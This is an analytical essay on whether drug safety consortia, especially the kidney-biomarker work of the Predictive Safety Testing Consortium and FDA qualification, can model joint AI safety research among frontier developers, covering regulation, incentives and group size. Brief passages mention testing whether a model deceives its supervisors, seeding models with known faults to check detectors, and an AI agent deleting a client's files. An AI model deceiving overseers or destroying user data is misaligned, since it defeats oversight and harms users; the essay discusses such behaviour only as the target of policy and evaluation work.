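# Drug safety consortia as a model for joint AI safety research: which differences matter

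## What is being compared, and how to judge a difference

A drug safety consortium is an ongoing arrangement in which competing drug firms pool data, money or staff to develop safety tests that all of them may use. The members still compete over the drugs themselves and share only ways to detect, early and reliably, whether a drug harms the liver, kidneys or other organs. One well-documented example is the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, which eight drug firms and a research institute launched in the United States in 2006 and which still operates.

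Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, seem at first like natural candidates to copy the drug safety consortia. They compete for customers, and each needs safety tests that outsiders will believe. In joint AI safety research, these competitors would work together to produce shared tests, safeguards or knowledge about incidents. Whether the drug consortium is a good model for this work depends on how the two industries differ. For example, drug regulators demand evidence before a sale, the drug industry has many large firms, and its science moves slowly. But any two industries differ in many ways, so listing the differences isn't enough. Knowing in some detail what the drug firms did helps identify which differences matter.

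### The kidney markers

A drug can injure the kidneys for some time before the standard tests show it. For decades, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA, EMA to Consider Additional Drug Safety Test Results* (2008), American and European regulators required drug firms to submit two blood tests, serum creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, which measure waste products that a healthy kidney clears. Because the kidney has much spare capacity, these levels can stay normal while tissue is dying.

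A pathologist can examine a rat's kidney under a microscope, but nobody takes kidney biopsies in a human trial just to monitor a new drug. As the Institute of Medicine's workshop summary *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety* (2009) explains, a firm whose candidate had damaged rat kidneys therefore had no good way to watch for the same damage in people, and might suspend the candidate without ever learning whether the rat result applied to humans. According to the same summary, only 40 to 60 percent of adverse animal findings predict toxicity in human trials, so quite often the rat result would not have applied.

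A better biomarker, meaning a measurable sign of injury or disease in the body (here a protein in urine), would help. Firms had already developed safety tests of this kind in their own laboratories, but the FDA (the US Food and Drug Administration) could make only limited use of them because no independent party had validated them, according to the launch announcement reprinted in Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006).

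To address this, the eight rival firms, among them Merck, Novartis, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, agreed in March 2006 to disclose the details of their methods and test each other's, to see whether the results held up in a second laboratory. The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit in Tucson, Arizona, would collect and summarise the results for the FDA, which advised the consortium without joining it. The institute served as a neutral convener, an independent body that holds members' data, runs the project and enforces its rules. It was a year old and had received more than $11 million from the State of Arizona, local governments, foundations and private donors. A working group on kidney injury also formed in 2006 and included 16 companies, according to the Institute of Medicine's summary.

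Fewer organizations than that produced the evidence. *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009), the FDA's account of how its staff judged the submission, describes short rat studies at three sites. Merck tested 11 substances that poison the kidney and nine that do not, Novartis tested eight and two, and the FDA's laboratories tested four and none. The poisons included well-known ones, such as the cancer drug cisplatin and the antibiotic gentamicin. Results on substances like these reveal little about what a firm has in development.

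In most of the studies, staff dosed the rats for one to three weeks, measured the proteins in their urine and the two old markers in their blood, and then examined the kidneys under a microscope. Pathologists at Merck and Novartis graded the damage from 0 to 5, using terms the consortium had agreed on. The analysts treated these grades as the truth and judged every marker, old or new, against them. For each marker, they plotted the share of injured animals it detected against the share of healthy animals it wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area under that curve is 1 for a perfect marker and 0.5 for a useless one. In Merck's data, two proteins, albumin and kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1), outperformed both blood markers. In Novartis's data, KIM-1 and clusterin outperformed them for damage to the kidney's tubules, and cystatin C and β2-microglobulin for damage to its filters.

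The consortium considered 22 markers and put forward seven. Between June and November 2007 it sent the American and European regulators one submission and eight supplements, partly because the FDA's reviewers kept finding gaps and asking for more. The FDA accepted all seven markers in its letter *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* (2008), addressed jointly to a scientist at Novartis, a scientist at Merck and the consortium's director.

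Regulators call such a decision qualification. Once a tool is qualified, any firm may rely on it for a stated purpose in its own applications without proving it again. The FDA's *About Biomarkers and Qualification* calls the stated purpose and conditions the context of use. In 2008 that context was narrow. Firms could choose to add the seven markers to rat studies of acute kidney injury, alongside the old blood tests and microscopy. The FDA did not qualify them for routine monitoring of people. Blank and colleagues acknowledged that the data were thin. The three sites had only two poisons in common, KIM-1 was the only new marker with results from every site, and the reviewers worried about whether the pathologists had read their slides blind.

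Human use took much longer. The FDA received data on a panel of six urine markers from the consortium and a partner foundation in July 2015, and qualified the panel for early trials in healthy volunteers in 2018, when the consortium was twelve years old. The Critical Path Institute, in *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, counts more than 90 nonclinical studies and more than ten clinical ones in the data that members have shared to support all their submissions. Yet Connor, Roberts and Tong (2024), in *Drug-induced kidney injury*, still name creatinine and urea nitrogen as the standard markers, and attribute 8 percent of drug failures before human trials and 9 percent of failures during them to kidney injury. The consortium has slowly added useful tests to the old ones without replacing them, and anyone who borrows this pattern should expect gains on a similar scale.

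### What "precompetitive" means

The drug industry calls this kind of work precompetitive, meaning that rivals agree to share the results because none of them expects to win customers by owning them. *The Precompetitive Space for Drug or Vaccine Development* (Barrett, 2023) sets two conditions for such work. The companies must all have the problem, and none may gain a competitive advantage from the solution. Kidney markers fit fairly well, because every large drug firm loses candidates to kidney damage and no doctor prescribes a drug because its maker had a better urine test for kidney damage in rats.

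The fit is not perfect. Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* reports that members may patent testing methods that come out of the collaboration but must give the other members access. The consortium would not have needed this rule if the methods had no commercial value. The Institute of Medicine's *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development* (2011) also records workshop speakers observing that the industry's idea of the precompetitive had been expanding and that firms drew the boundary in different places. "Precompetitive" is therefore a judgement that particular firms make about particular work at a particular time, and can later change, so no fixed class of AI research is precompetitive by nature.

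### What AI developers could share

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a paper on American competition law, lists a broad range of ways labs could collaborate: joint testing, disclosure of incidents, exchange of methods, pooled computing power, models built together for use in tests, common standards, and agreements to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Pauses differ from the rest because they restrain output and produce no knowledge, and pooled computing power is an input. The remaining activities yield four kinds of product.

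The closest AI equivalent of a kidney marker is a shared evaluation. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it misleads the people who supervise it. Developers can build such a test together, or each can run its own tests on the other's model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot that Felstead cites. In one respect, the pilot went further than Merck and Novartis, which checked each other's methods in rats, mostly with old poisons, but did not test each other's new drugs.

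Incident reports are accounts of failures and near-misses that developers share so that others don't repeat the same mistakes. Drug companies file similar reports, but they send them to regulators' databases of side effects. The consortium played no part in that reporting, so its record is little evidence of whether rivals would voluntarily tell each other about their failures.

Safeguards are protections around a finished model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon. The kidney project has no real counterpart to them, because a marker detects harm but doesn't prevent it. Training methods have even less in common with the project. A method that makes a model behave as its developer intends changes the product itself, and may also make it more capable or easier to sell. The drug equivalent would be Merck teaching Novartis to design less toxic molecules, and nothing in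 the consortium's record suggests that Merck would do that.

The analogy therefore works best for evaluations, and a difference that is trivial for them may make it fail for training methods. The form of cooperation also differs. The drug firms went through a convener from the start, while Felstead concentrates on direct dealings between developers, arguing that these allow deeper cooperation and binding commitments. Felstead treats the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which several developers already exchange some information, as a complement to these dealings.

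### When a difference breaks an analogy

An argument from analogy moves from a case that people know well to one that they know less well. In its crude form it goes like this: drug firms and AI developers have a lot in common; a safety consortium worked for drug firms; so one would probably work for AI developers. The weak point is "a lot in common". *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician with experience of clinical trials, begins with a description that fits both industries: great benefits, severe risks, extensive expertise, development costs above $100 million. All of that may be true, and it does nothing to explain why Merck and Novartis put their rat data in one submission. (The essay is about testing, not about consortia, and its author goes on to list a good many differences.)

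In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse called the known similarities between two cases the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy, and the properties not yet known to be either the neutral analogy. She also distinguished two kinds of relation. Horizontal relations are similarities between an item in one case and its counterpart in the other. Vertical relations connect features within a single case, typically as cause and effect. Similarities support a prediction only if the vertical relations are such that the shared features helped to produce the outcome in the known case.

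Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), turned this into two requirements. First, the known case must have a definite connection between the shared features and the outcome, which he called the prior association. Second, there must be some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case. The second requirement fails if there is a critical difference between the cases, meaning one that removes something the connection depends on. Other differences don't defeat the argument, however large or striking they are.

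The most striking difference is that one industry tests chemicals on animals and the other tests software. This difference is harmless, because the kidney project used rats as repeatable subjects on which anyone could try a marker, and AI models serve that purpose at least as well. The difference may even favour AI. Novartis used a different strain of rat from the one in most of Merck's studies, and regulators wanted evidence that the two sets of results were comparable. A second AI developer can run an evaluation unchanged, although the tools and instructions around a model can still shift its score.

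The kidney markers are a single success, so they cannot show which of the consortium's many features were responsible. Its other projects help a little, because they had the same convener, much the same rules and the same regulators. The FDA has since qualified a liver marker, but markers for injury to muscle, blood vessels and the pancreas have so far received only letters of support, in which a regulator encourages further study. So a convener, willing rivals and an interested regulator are not enough if the science doesn't work out, and any claim that a given feature made the consortium work deserves some suspicion.

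Three questions about any proposed difference follow from all this.

1. What work did the feature do in the drug case?
2. Does AI lack it?
3. Can a substitute do that work at a cost below the project's benefit?

Asking what a feature contributed to the drug safety consortia means looking for what Bartha calls the prior association. Establishing whether AI lacks that feature moves it from Hesse's neutral analogy, which covers features not yet known to be shared, to the positive or negative analogy. The question about substitutes comes from neither Hesse nor Bartha. They were concerned with inference, which takes the new case as given, but someone designing an institution can add a missing part.

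The answers determine how much each difference matters. If the feature did not help the drug consortium succeed, or if AI has it too, the difference is harmless. If AI has something better, the difference favours a consortium. If the feature did help and AI lacks it, but other rules, members or institutions can supply it, an AI consortium can design around the difference. A difference defeats the model only when AI lacks something the drug consortium depended on and no practical substitute exists.

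The pathologist's slide is a good first case. It gave the rival drug firms an agreed truth, without which they could have argued indefinitely about whose marker was better. Some AI evaluations have an equivalent, since a model either breaks into the test network or fails to. But if a test is supposed to reveal whether a model deceives its supervisors, there is nothing comparable to check the result against. Developers could instead train models with a known fault and see which tests find it, which would be one use for the jointly built models on Felstead's list. This is close to what the drug firms did when they gave rats a known poison, and it raises the same worry, because a planted fault may resemble a natural one no better than a rat resembles a patient. On balance, it looks as though developers can design around this difference at some expense, but with weaker evidence at the end than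 the drug firms had.

### The participation test

Even a sound design needs members. The participation test is a rule of thumb for whether a given firm would join, with no standing in economics beyond ordinary cost–benefit reasoning. A firm joins if

(B + R) × u > C/n + L + S + H

The left side is what the firm expects to gain, and the right side is what it expects to lose, both in money. The table defines each term and gives an invented value for it, using an imaginary drug firm deciding whether to join a kidney-marker project.

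| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Benefit to the firm's own product: it drops harmful candidates sooner | $6 million |
| R | Credit from regulators: it can use the marker in applications and keep a promising candidate alive | $14 million |
| u | Share of the result's useful life left on delivery | 0.9 (two years of work, twenty years of use counted from the start) |
| C | Total cost of the project | $40 million |
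| n | Number of members that share the cost | 16 |
| L | Legal risk, chiefly under competition law | $0.5 million |
| S | Advantage passed to rivals | $2 million |
| H | Expected harm from leaks | $0.5 million |

The gain is (6 + 14) × 0.9, or $18 million. The loss is 40/16 + 0.5 + 2 + 0.5, or $5.5 million, so the firm joins. It would not have done the work alone, because the full $40 million is more than twice what the marker is worth to it, and the FDA would have given little credit to a marker that only one firm had tested.

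Changing one term at a time shows which changes would reverse the decision. If no regulator cared about the result, R would be zero and the gain would drop to $5.4 million, just under the loss, so the firm would stay out. Delay matters less. If the work takes twelve years, as it did for the human panel, u falls to 0.4 and the gain to $8 million, which is still enough. With these numbers, the firm could accept a delay of up to fourteen and a half years. This depends entirely on the assumption that a kidney marker stays useful for two decades, which is reasonable for a field that has relied on the same two blood tests for so long. A result with a useful life of two years would be worth nothing after two years of work, however large R was.

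R needs care even in the drug case. The 2008 decision let firms use the markers but did not require it, and firms that collected the results had to give them to the FDA, as Occupational Health & Safety reported. An extra test could therefore produce unwelcome results that a firm had to submit. The position was worse before qualification, when, according to the Institute of Medicine's summary, there were few incentives and "many disincentives" to adding unproven markers to regulated studies. Part of the credit firms got from qualification was probably relief from that risk.

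B and R should also include only what the firm would miss by staying out, which is the hardest part to estimate. Ten papers on the seven markers appeared in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2010 (Critical Path Institute, 2010), and qualification is open to both members and outsiders. A firm that felt sure the other fifteen would finish the work could have waited and used the results for free. Barrett thinks firms that stay out usually lose more than they realise because they miss the working relationships, but he gives no figures. Having a say in which markers go forward is also worth something. Still, a firm that expects the project to succeed without it should enter much smaller numbers than those in the table.

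The terms also differ from firm to firm. S is larger for a company that knows more than its rivals, so the firm with the most to contribute may have the strongest reason to stay out. A consortium can do without a few firms that fail the test, as long as none of them has data or expertise that the others cannot replace.

The participation test also doesn't measure whether a project is worth doing. It counts only the benefit that reaches the firm, whereas the question about substitutes weighs the cost of a substitute against the benefit to everyone, including the public. The two can give very different answers when the people at risk are not customers. According to the physician's essay, drugs have little or no history of harming people who never took them, while many suspect that AI could seriously harm bystanders. If so, the gap between public and private benefit is wider for AI, and more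 projects will be worth doing even though no developer has reason to join them. Someone outside the industry then has to change one of the terms in the test, for instance by paying part of C, as Arizona and its local governments did when they helped fund the Critical Path Institute.

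## Who will accept the evidence: regulators of drugs and of AI

The imaginary drug firm in the participation test joined its kidney project only because of R, the credit it expected from regulators. AI developers face regulators too, so their reason to join a similar project may depend largely on what those regulators can do with a safety test once it is built.

### Why one accepted test draws rivals together

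American law forbids a firm to sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and the firm has to supply the evidence. A firm that can't settle a doubt about safety may lose the drug and everything it has spent on it. Its rivals don't share that loss, but every large drug firm runs the same risk with its own candidates, so each would pay something for a better test.

Qualification turns this common worry into a reason to pool money. Any firm can use a qualified marker in its applications, so a firm that paid for all the evidence couldn't keep the marker to itself. Firms that share the cost get the same right to use the marker for much less. Together they also bring more data than one firm could, which helps persuade reviewers.

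The same openness gives firms a reason to let others pay. *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), a set of reform proposals from the American advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, lists among the programme's weaknesses that individual sponsors or consortia bear the costs while the evidence becomes available to everyone.

### The three stages

Congress set out the present procedure in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. An applicant first submits a letter of intent, which names the marker and proposes a context of use. If the FDA accepts the letter, the applicant writes a qualification plan for studying and validating the marker. After doing this work, the applicant submits a full qualification package with the evidence, and the FDA decides whether to qualify the marker. The agency aims to review the letter within three months, the plan within six and the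 package within ten (Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, 2025, *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?*). It charges no fee and sets applicants no deadline between stages.

The stages suit a consortium because its members can find out whether the FDA is interested before they pay for most of the studies. A finance department may well agree to fund a letter even if it would refuse to fund six years of laboratory work without that information.

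### How strong the pull has been

The FDA's programme has qualified few biomarkers, which suggests that qualification is not a powerful incentive. In *Hurry Up and Wait*, Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) recorded the type, stage and dates of every biomarker project in the FDA's public database as of July 1, 2025. The FDA had accepted 61 of the 99 projects into the programme. Safety markers were the largest group, with 18. Only eight of the 61 had been qualified, four of them safety markers. Seven of the eight were qualified before the Cures Act and the last in 2018, also under the older rules, so no marker had yet gone through the newer three-stage procedure from start to finish.

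The FDA took a median of six months to review a letter of intent, twice its target, and 14 months to review a plan, at least twice its target. For the twelve letters that arrived after the agency published its final guidance in November 2020, the median review time rose to 13.4 months. Applicants took a median of 32 months to write a plan. Adding the three overall medians gives a rough figure of 52 months before anyone submits a full package. Applicants' own work accounts for more than half of that time, so faster reviews alone would not fix the delay.

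Many of the 61 projects are still under way, so eight out of 61 isn't a success rate. Collins and colleagues work for Friends of Cancer Research, which wants Congress to change the programme, but their numbers come from the FDA's own records. Friends of Cancer Research's *The Biomarker Qualification Program* adds that the FDA has qualified one more marker since the analysis, bringing the total to nine.

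Qualification also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will give a tool much weight. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at the drug firm Genentech, studied a related FDA programme for clinical outcome assessments, which are mostly questionnaires that record how patients feel and function. By October 2024 the FDA had qualified seven out of 86, taking about six years on average. Three of the seven had supported the FDA's reviews of 11 medicines, but never as the main measure of whether a drug worked. One of the three was a questionnaire about flare-ups of chronic lung disease, which the FDA qualified in 2014. When a firm later asked to use it as a secondary measure for a lung drug, the agency replied that it was better suited to exploratory use. A different questionnaire, which the FDA had not qualified, appeared on that drug's label.

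Firms can also get a marker accepted by arguing for it in the application for one drug. Friends of Cancer Research notes that this can be faster and keeps the firm's data private, although the acceptance usually covers only that drug. A firm in a hurry will often prefer this route. Having that option probably discourages firms from seeking qualification as much as the FDA's delays do.

In the participation test, the invented firm expected $14 million of regulatory credit after two years and treated it as certain. Suppose it instead gives qualification a 13 percent chance, based on the eight out of 61 and probably too low, and expects to wait twelve years, as long as the human kidney panel took. The longer wait lowers u to 0.4 for the regulatory credit, which is then worth 14 × 0.13 × 0.4, or about $0.7 million. The firm can use the marker in its own laboratories as soon as the science is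 done, so that benefit is still worth 6 × 0.9, or $5.4 million. The total benefit is $6.1 million against a cost of $5.5 million, so the firm still joins, but by a small margin. Almost nine-tenths of the benefit comes from its own use of the marker.

The mix of applicants for qualification fits this picture fairly well. In the questionnaire programme, public-private partnerships submitted 37 of the 86 projects, academics 36 and private companies only 13. The Critical Path Institute, which convened the kidney project, alone submitted 19. As one would expect, companies seldom pay for a shared tool on their own. But the academics had no drugs awaiting approval, so regulatory credit of the kind in the participation test can't have motivated them.

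Some drug consortia formed without qualification as their main aim. In eTOX, a European project that began in 2010, thirteen drug firms pooled old animal toxicity reports to train software that predicts toxicity. Ten large firms founded TransCelerate BioPharma in 2012 to make clinical trials cheaper and less repetitive to run. Both promised members savings in their own work, and eTOX also received European public funding. Regulatory demand therefore can't directly explain every consortium, but both of these still depended on it. The firms had old toxicity reports to pool only because regulators require animal studies before human trials, and regulators also require most of the trials that TransCelerate wanted to improve. An AI consortium without regulators would lack both this supply of comparable records and the prospect of qualification.

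The 2026 reform proposals are meant to make qualification easier to obtain. Friends of Cancer Research, whose working group included staff from the Critical Path Institute and several drug firms, wants the FDA to publish more of its reasoning, keep to its review times and make clear that its reviewers should not reassess the evidence behind a qualified marker. It also wants dedicated funding, because qualification now competes for staff with drug applications, for which firms pay fees. The FDA has acknowledged that limited resources and competing priorities affect its review times.

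The most ambitious proposal would replace the single yes-or-no decision with four tiers. The FDA would first recognise that a tool measures something reliably, and then that there is early evidence the measurement is meaningful. Next it would allow defined uses in trials, and finally it would qualify the marker for use across drug programmes. Congress would have to change the law to allow this. The idea carries over to AI quite easily, because showing that a second laboratory gets the same score on an evaluation is much simpler than showing that the score predicts real-world harm. A regulator with tiers could give credit for a repeatable score before anyone has shown that it predicts harm.

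### What AI law requires

The main AI laws and proposals differ in whether they require reports of what a developer did, audits by outsiders, or test results showing how a model performed. Qualification would also need a body with the power to declare that a particular test will count for every developer.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes furthest towards requiring test results. Article 55 obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including evaluation results, and in many cases must bring in independent evaluators. The Act also contains something close to qualification. If European standards bodies write a standard for these duties and the European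 Commission accepts it, a developer that follows the standard is legally presumed to have complied. A shared evaluation inside such a standard would then count for all developers at once, much as a kidney marker does.

American states have mostly required reports from AI developers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner by a member of the non-profit Fathom, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as making developers publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. It criticizes this approach for leaving developers "grading their own homework". According to a legal digest on Mondaq, Illinois's SB 315 is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models. An audit makes a false report riskier for the developer, but it doesn't settle which test the developer should have used.

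President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. It lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release, and the government will write classified benchmarks to decide which models are advanced enough to be covered. The order creates no licence and doesn't require developers to take part. Unlike the state laws, it provides for a common set of benchmarks for all developers. But the benchmarks sort models by their skill at cyberattack and don't certify that any of them is safe, and because they are classified, no developer could cite them to a customer or a court.

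The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Its requirements increase with company size. Every developer of a frontier model would publish a machine-readable report on each new model. Developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they had followed it. The largest, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework itself was adequate and to report at least every six months.

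The bill's licensing rules come close to qualification, because a new official in the Commerce Department would approve or reject AI safety tests. A would-be verifier must submit a plan that lists its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the official must find every element adequate before granting the licence. The official must also revoke the licence if advances in technology make the methods obsolete. However, the approval covers only that verifier's plan. A developer couldn't insist that a different verifier accept an approved test, and the rules give a group of developers no way to submit a test of their own.

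The table sums up the position in December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Evidence required | Can anyone approve a test for all developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Test results and reports; outside evaluators in many cases under the code | Yes in principle, through a European standard |
| California SB 53 | In force | Report | No |
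| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Report | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Report and yearly audit | None known |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Access to the model, which the government tests | The government sets common benchmarks but keeps them secret |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Reports, yearly audit, verifier's assessment | No; Commerce would approve each verifier's methods |

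The FRONTIER Act may change a good deal before it becomes law, if it ever does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

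One of Trahan's changes matters for shared tests. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Under her November outline, state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. That may well be better for the public, but it could also leave developers with several authorities that each want different evidence, and a test that only one of them accepts is less useful. The drug firms had this problem on a smaller scale and got around it by sending the same kidney data to the American and European regulators. Several authorities can therefore use the same test, but somebody has to arrange the joint review.

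### Who loses when a model is unsafe

Drug regulators have power because a firm can't sell a drug until it produces enough evidence. Missing evidence therefore costs the firm money every month. None of the AI laws and proposals in the table works like this. A developer with no good test for some danger can say so truthfully in its report and release the model anyway.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop the release of an AI model, but it would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas drug regulation puts it on the firm. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single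 incident of certain kinds. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer objected, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

Developers also face penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the reporting and verification rules and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. These penalties give them a strong reason to file their reports and obey, but a much weaker reason to invent a better test. A better test could even hurt the developer that runs it, because a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Drug firms faced a milder version of this problem, which qualification eased by letting them know in advance how the FDA would interpret a marker's result.

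The maker of an unsafe model bears some of the cost through lawsuits and lost customers. But bystanders aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere, and a satisfied customer has little reason to leave just because the model might help a stranger attack a hospital. R is therefore small for AI today. It consists mostly of easier paperwork and fewer arguments with auditors, plus any value the European standard may eventually have.

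### Who else could want the evidence

A consortium can still form on B alone, as eTOX did, if members want the tests for their own use. The missing R has to come from someone with power over developers who wants better evidence and agrees to accept the same test from all of them. Large buyers, insurers, auditors and a government institute are the plausible candidates.

Large buyers could act soonest, since they need no new law. A bank or a ministry can refuse to buy a model that has not passed a named evaluation, and if enough buyers required the same evaluation, developers would have a reason to build it together. The American government is the obvious buyer to start, but its demands currently have a different aim. A June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, which Mondaq also summarises, requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a system that soldiers depend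 on without the government's approval. That protects the buyer but does little for bystanders. Private buyers have much the same bias, because they pay for reliability in their own work. Purchasing is failing as a substitute for regulation if contracts mention safety tests but each buyer writes its own, or if developers that fail the tests still win the contracts.

Insurers have a better record of creating shared tests. In the 1890s fire insurers in Chicago paid for electrical testing at the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because faulty wiring was costing them money and they could count the fires. Catastrophic AI risk has no such claims history, and an insurer loses no more than the policy limit, which may be far below the damage. Insurers could more plausibly support tests for common, moderate losses, such as an AI agent deleting a client's files. Legislators would have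 to help by clarifying who pays for which harms or by requiring cover. Insurance does not replace a regulator if premiums stay the same whether a model passes or fails, or if policies exclude the worst cases.

Auditors have the most political support. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes no large bloc against them, and reports Representative Sam Liccardo's view that both the big developers and safety advocates already favour outside audits. What an audit adds depends on its question. A compliance audit asks whether the developer kept its promises, and a developer that promised a poor test can pass. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have to ask whether the precautions were adequate, which requires good tests, and they could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be unsafe. (A verifier that had spotted the problem and recommended a sound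 remedy would be excused if the developer ignored it.)

Fathom (2026), which championed this model, argues that competition between verifiers will keep their methods up to date, whereas a test written into law would stay fixed. This is a serious argument because the field moves so fast. But competition also makes the test a commercial product, which is a drawback for joint research. A verifier could win clients with a better evaluation, and would then have the same reason to keep it secret as a drug firm has with a promising molecule. Developing evaluations would no longer be precompetitive work for the verifiers. Developers also choose and pay their verifiers, so a lenient one might attract business. The bill offers some protection by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry.

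The June draft of the legislation was more worrying on this point because, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would have made verifiers immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. The office's summary of the July bill lists no such immunity. In a statement on Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the July bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked its sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

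Congress's auditors would report every year on the market for verifiers and how independent the verifiers are. They could add a more direct check by giving the same model to two verifiers without telling either about the other. If the two reached opposite conclusions, or if developers regularly switched verifiers after a bad report, licensed competition would not be producing evidence that outsiders can trust.

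A government institute could do what the FDA does and qualify an evaluation for a specific context of use. In a hypothetical example, the institute might accept a test as support for the claim that a model cannot break into a company network without human help, provided the tester gives the model the listed tools and at least a hundred attempts, and repeats the test after every major update. Developers would apply jointly, the institute would publish its reasons, and any developer could then rely on the test.

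The United States has the beginnings of such a body. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026), which the committee approved 29 to 0, would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation under the Secretary of Commerce. Congress would have to give the center explicit power to qualify evaluations. It would also have to give qualification practical effect, for example by requiring licensed verifiers to accept a qualified test within its context of use or explain in writing why they would not. Without some obligation to accept it, a test would be largely passed over, as the lung questionnaire was despite its official approval. In Europe, the Commission and the standards bodies could reach much the same result under the existing Act.

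With both powers in place, an AI consortium seems able to work around the lack of a drug-style regulator, at least for evaluations. The institute would cost little compared with what developers spend. The bill would already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of their registration, and Congress could extend those fees to reviews. That would avoid the FDA's mistake of leaving qualification to compete for staff with work that firms pay for. The argument is weaker for safeguards and training methods, because a regulator can more easily accept a common test than tell rival companies to build their products the same way.

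The FDA's record also suggests how to tell whether the institute is working. Collins and colleagues could count the qualified markers and measure the delays only because the law makes the agency publish information on every submission, as FDA's *Status of Biomarker Qualification Submissions* sets out. An AI institute should keep a similar public list from its first day, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If after two or three years the list held many letters of intent and no qualified tests, or if developers were still submitting their own private tests where a qualified one existed, Congress would know that the substitute had failed. Nobody published the count for the drug programme until it had run for almost nine years under the Cures Act.

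## How having only a few rivals changes the incentive to cooperate

A government institute can qualify a joint test only if AI developers build one together, and there are far fewer frontier developers than large drug firms. The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium began with only eight drug firms, or five by the count in *FDA Release* from the Critical Path Institute (C-Path). By the time the kidney results came out, according to C-Path, it had over 200 scientists from non-profit organisations and the sixteen largest drug companies.

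By rough estimates, no company receives more than a few percent of the world's spending on prescription drugs, and the ten largest together receive less than half. Many drug companies hardly compete with each other, because a company that sells cancer drugs loses no sales when another company's diabetes drug does well.

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, voluntarily promising safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia mainly sells chips, which leaves five frontier developers. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), only those three are planning a joint safety body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set benchmarks for the three companies'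 public safety commitments and help developers test models before release.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should take responsibility for its own products. Meta could still sign the accord, which sets no penalties. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are also outside the planned body, as are many smaller firms that build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

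### The case for a small group

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument that small groups cooperate more easily. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) studied goods that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose such a good costs $12 million and is worth $48 million to an industry. With three equal firms, each gains $16 million, so any one of them would rather pay the whole bill than go without. With sixteen equal firms, each gains $3 million, so none would pay the whole bill alone. If the firms are unequal, the largest gains the most and tends to pay for the others, which Olson (2008), in *Collective Action*, called the "exploitation of the great by the small".

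This arithmetic assumes that the members divide a fixed benefit. That fits an industry's reputation fairly well, but sixteen firms can use a safety test as fully as three can. For tests, the small group's advantage is more that its members can see who is doing the work. An idle member might go unnoticed among sixteen firms but can't among three. Bargaining is also simpler, since three firms form three pairs and sixteen form 120.

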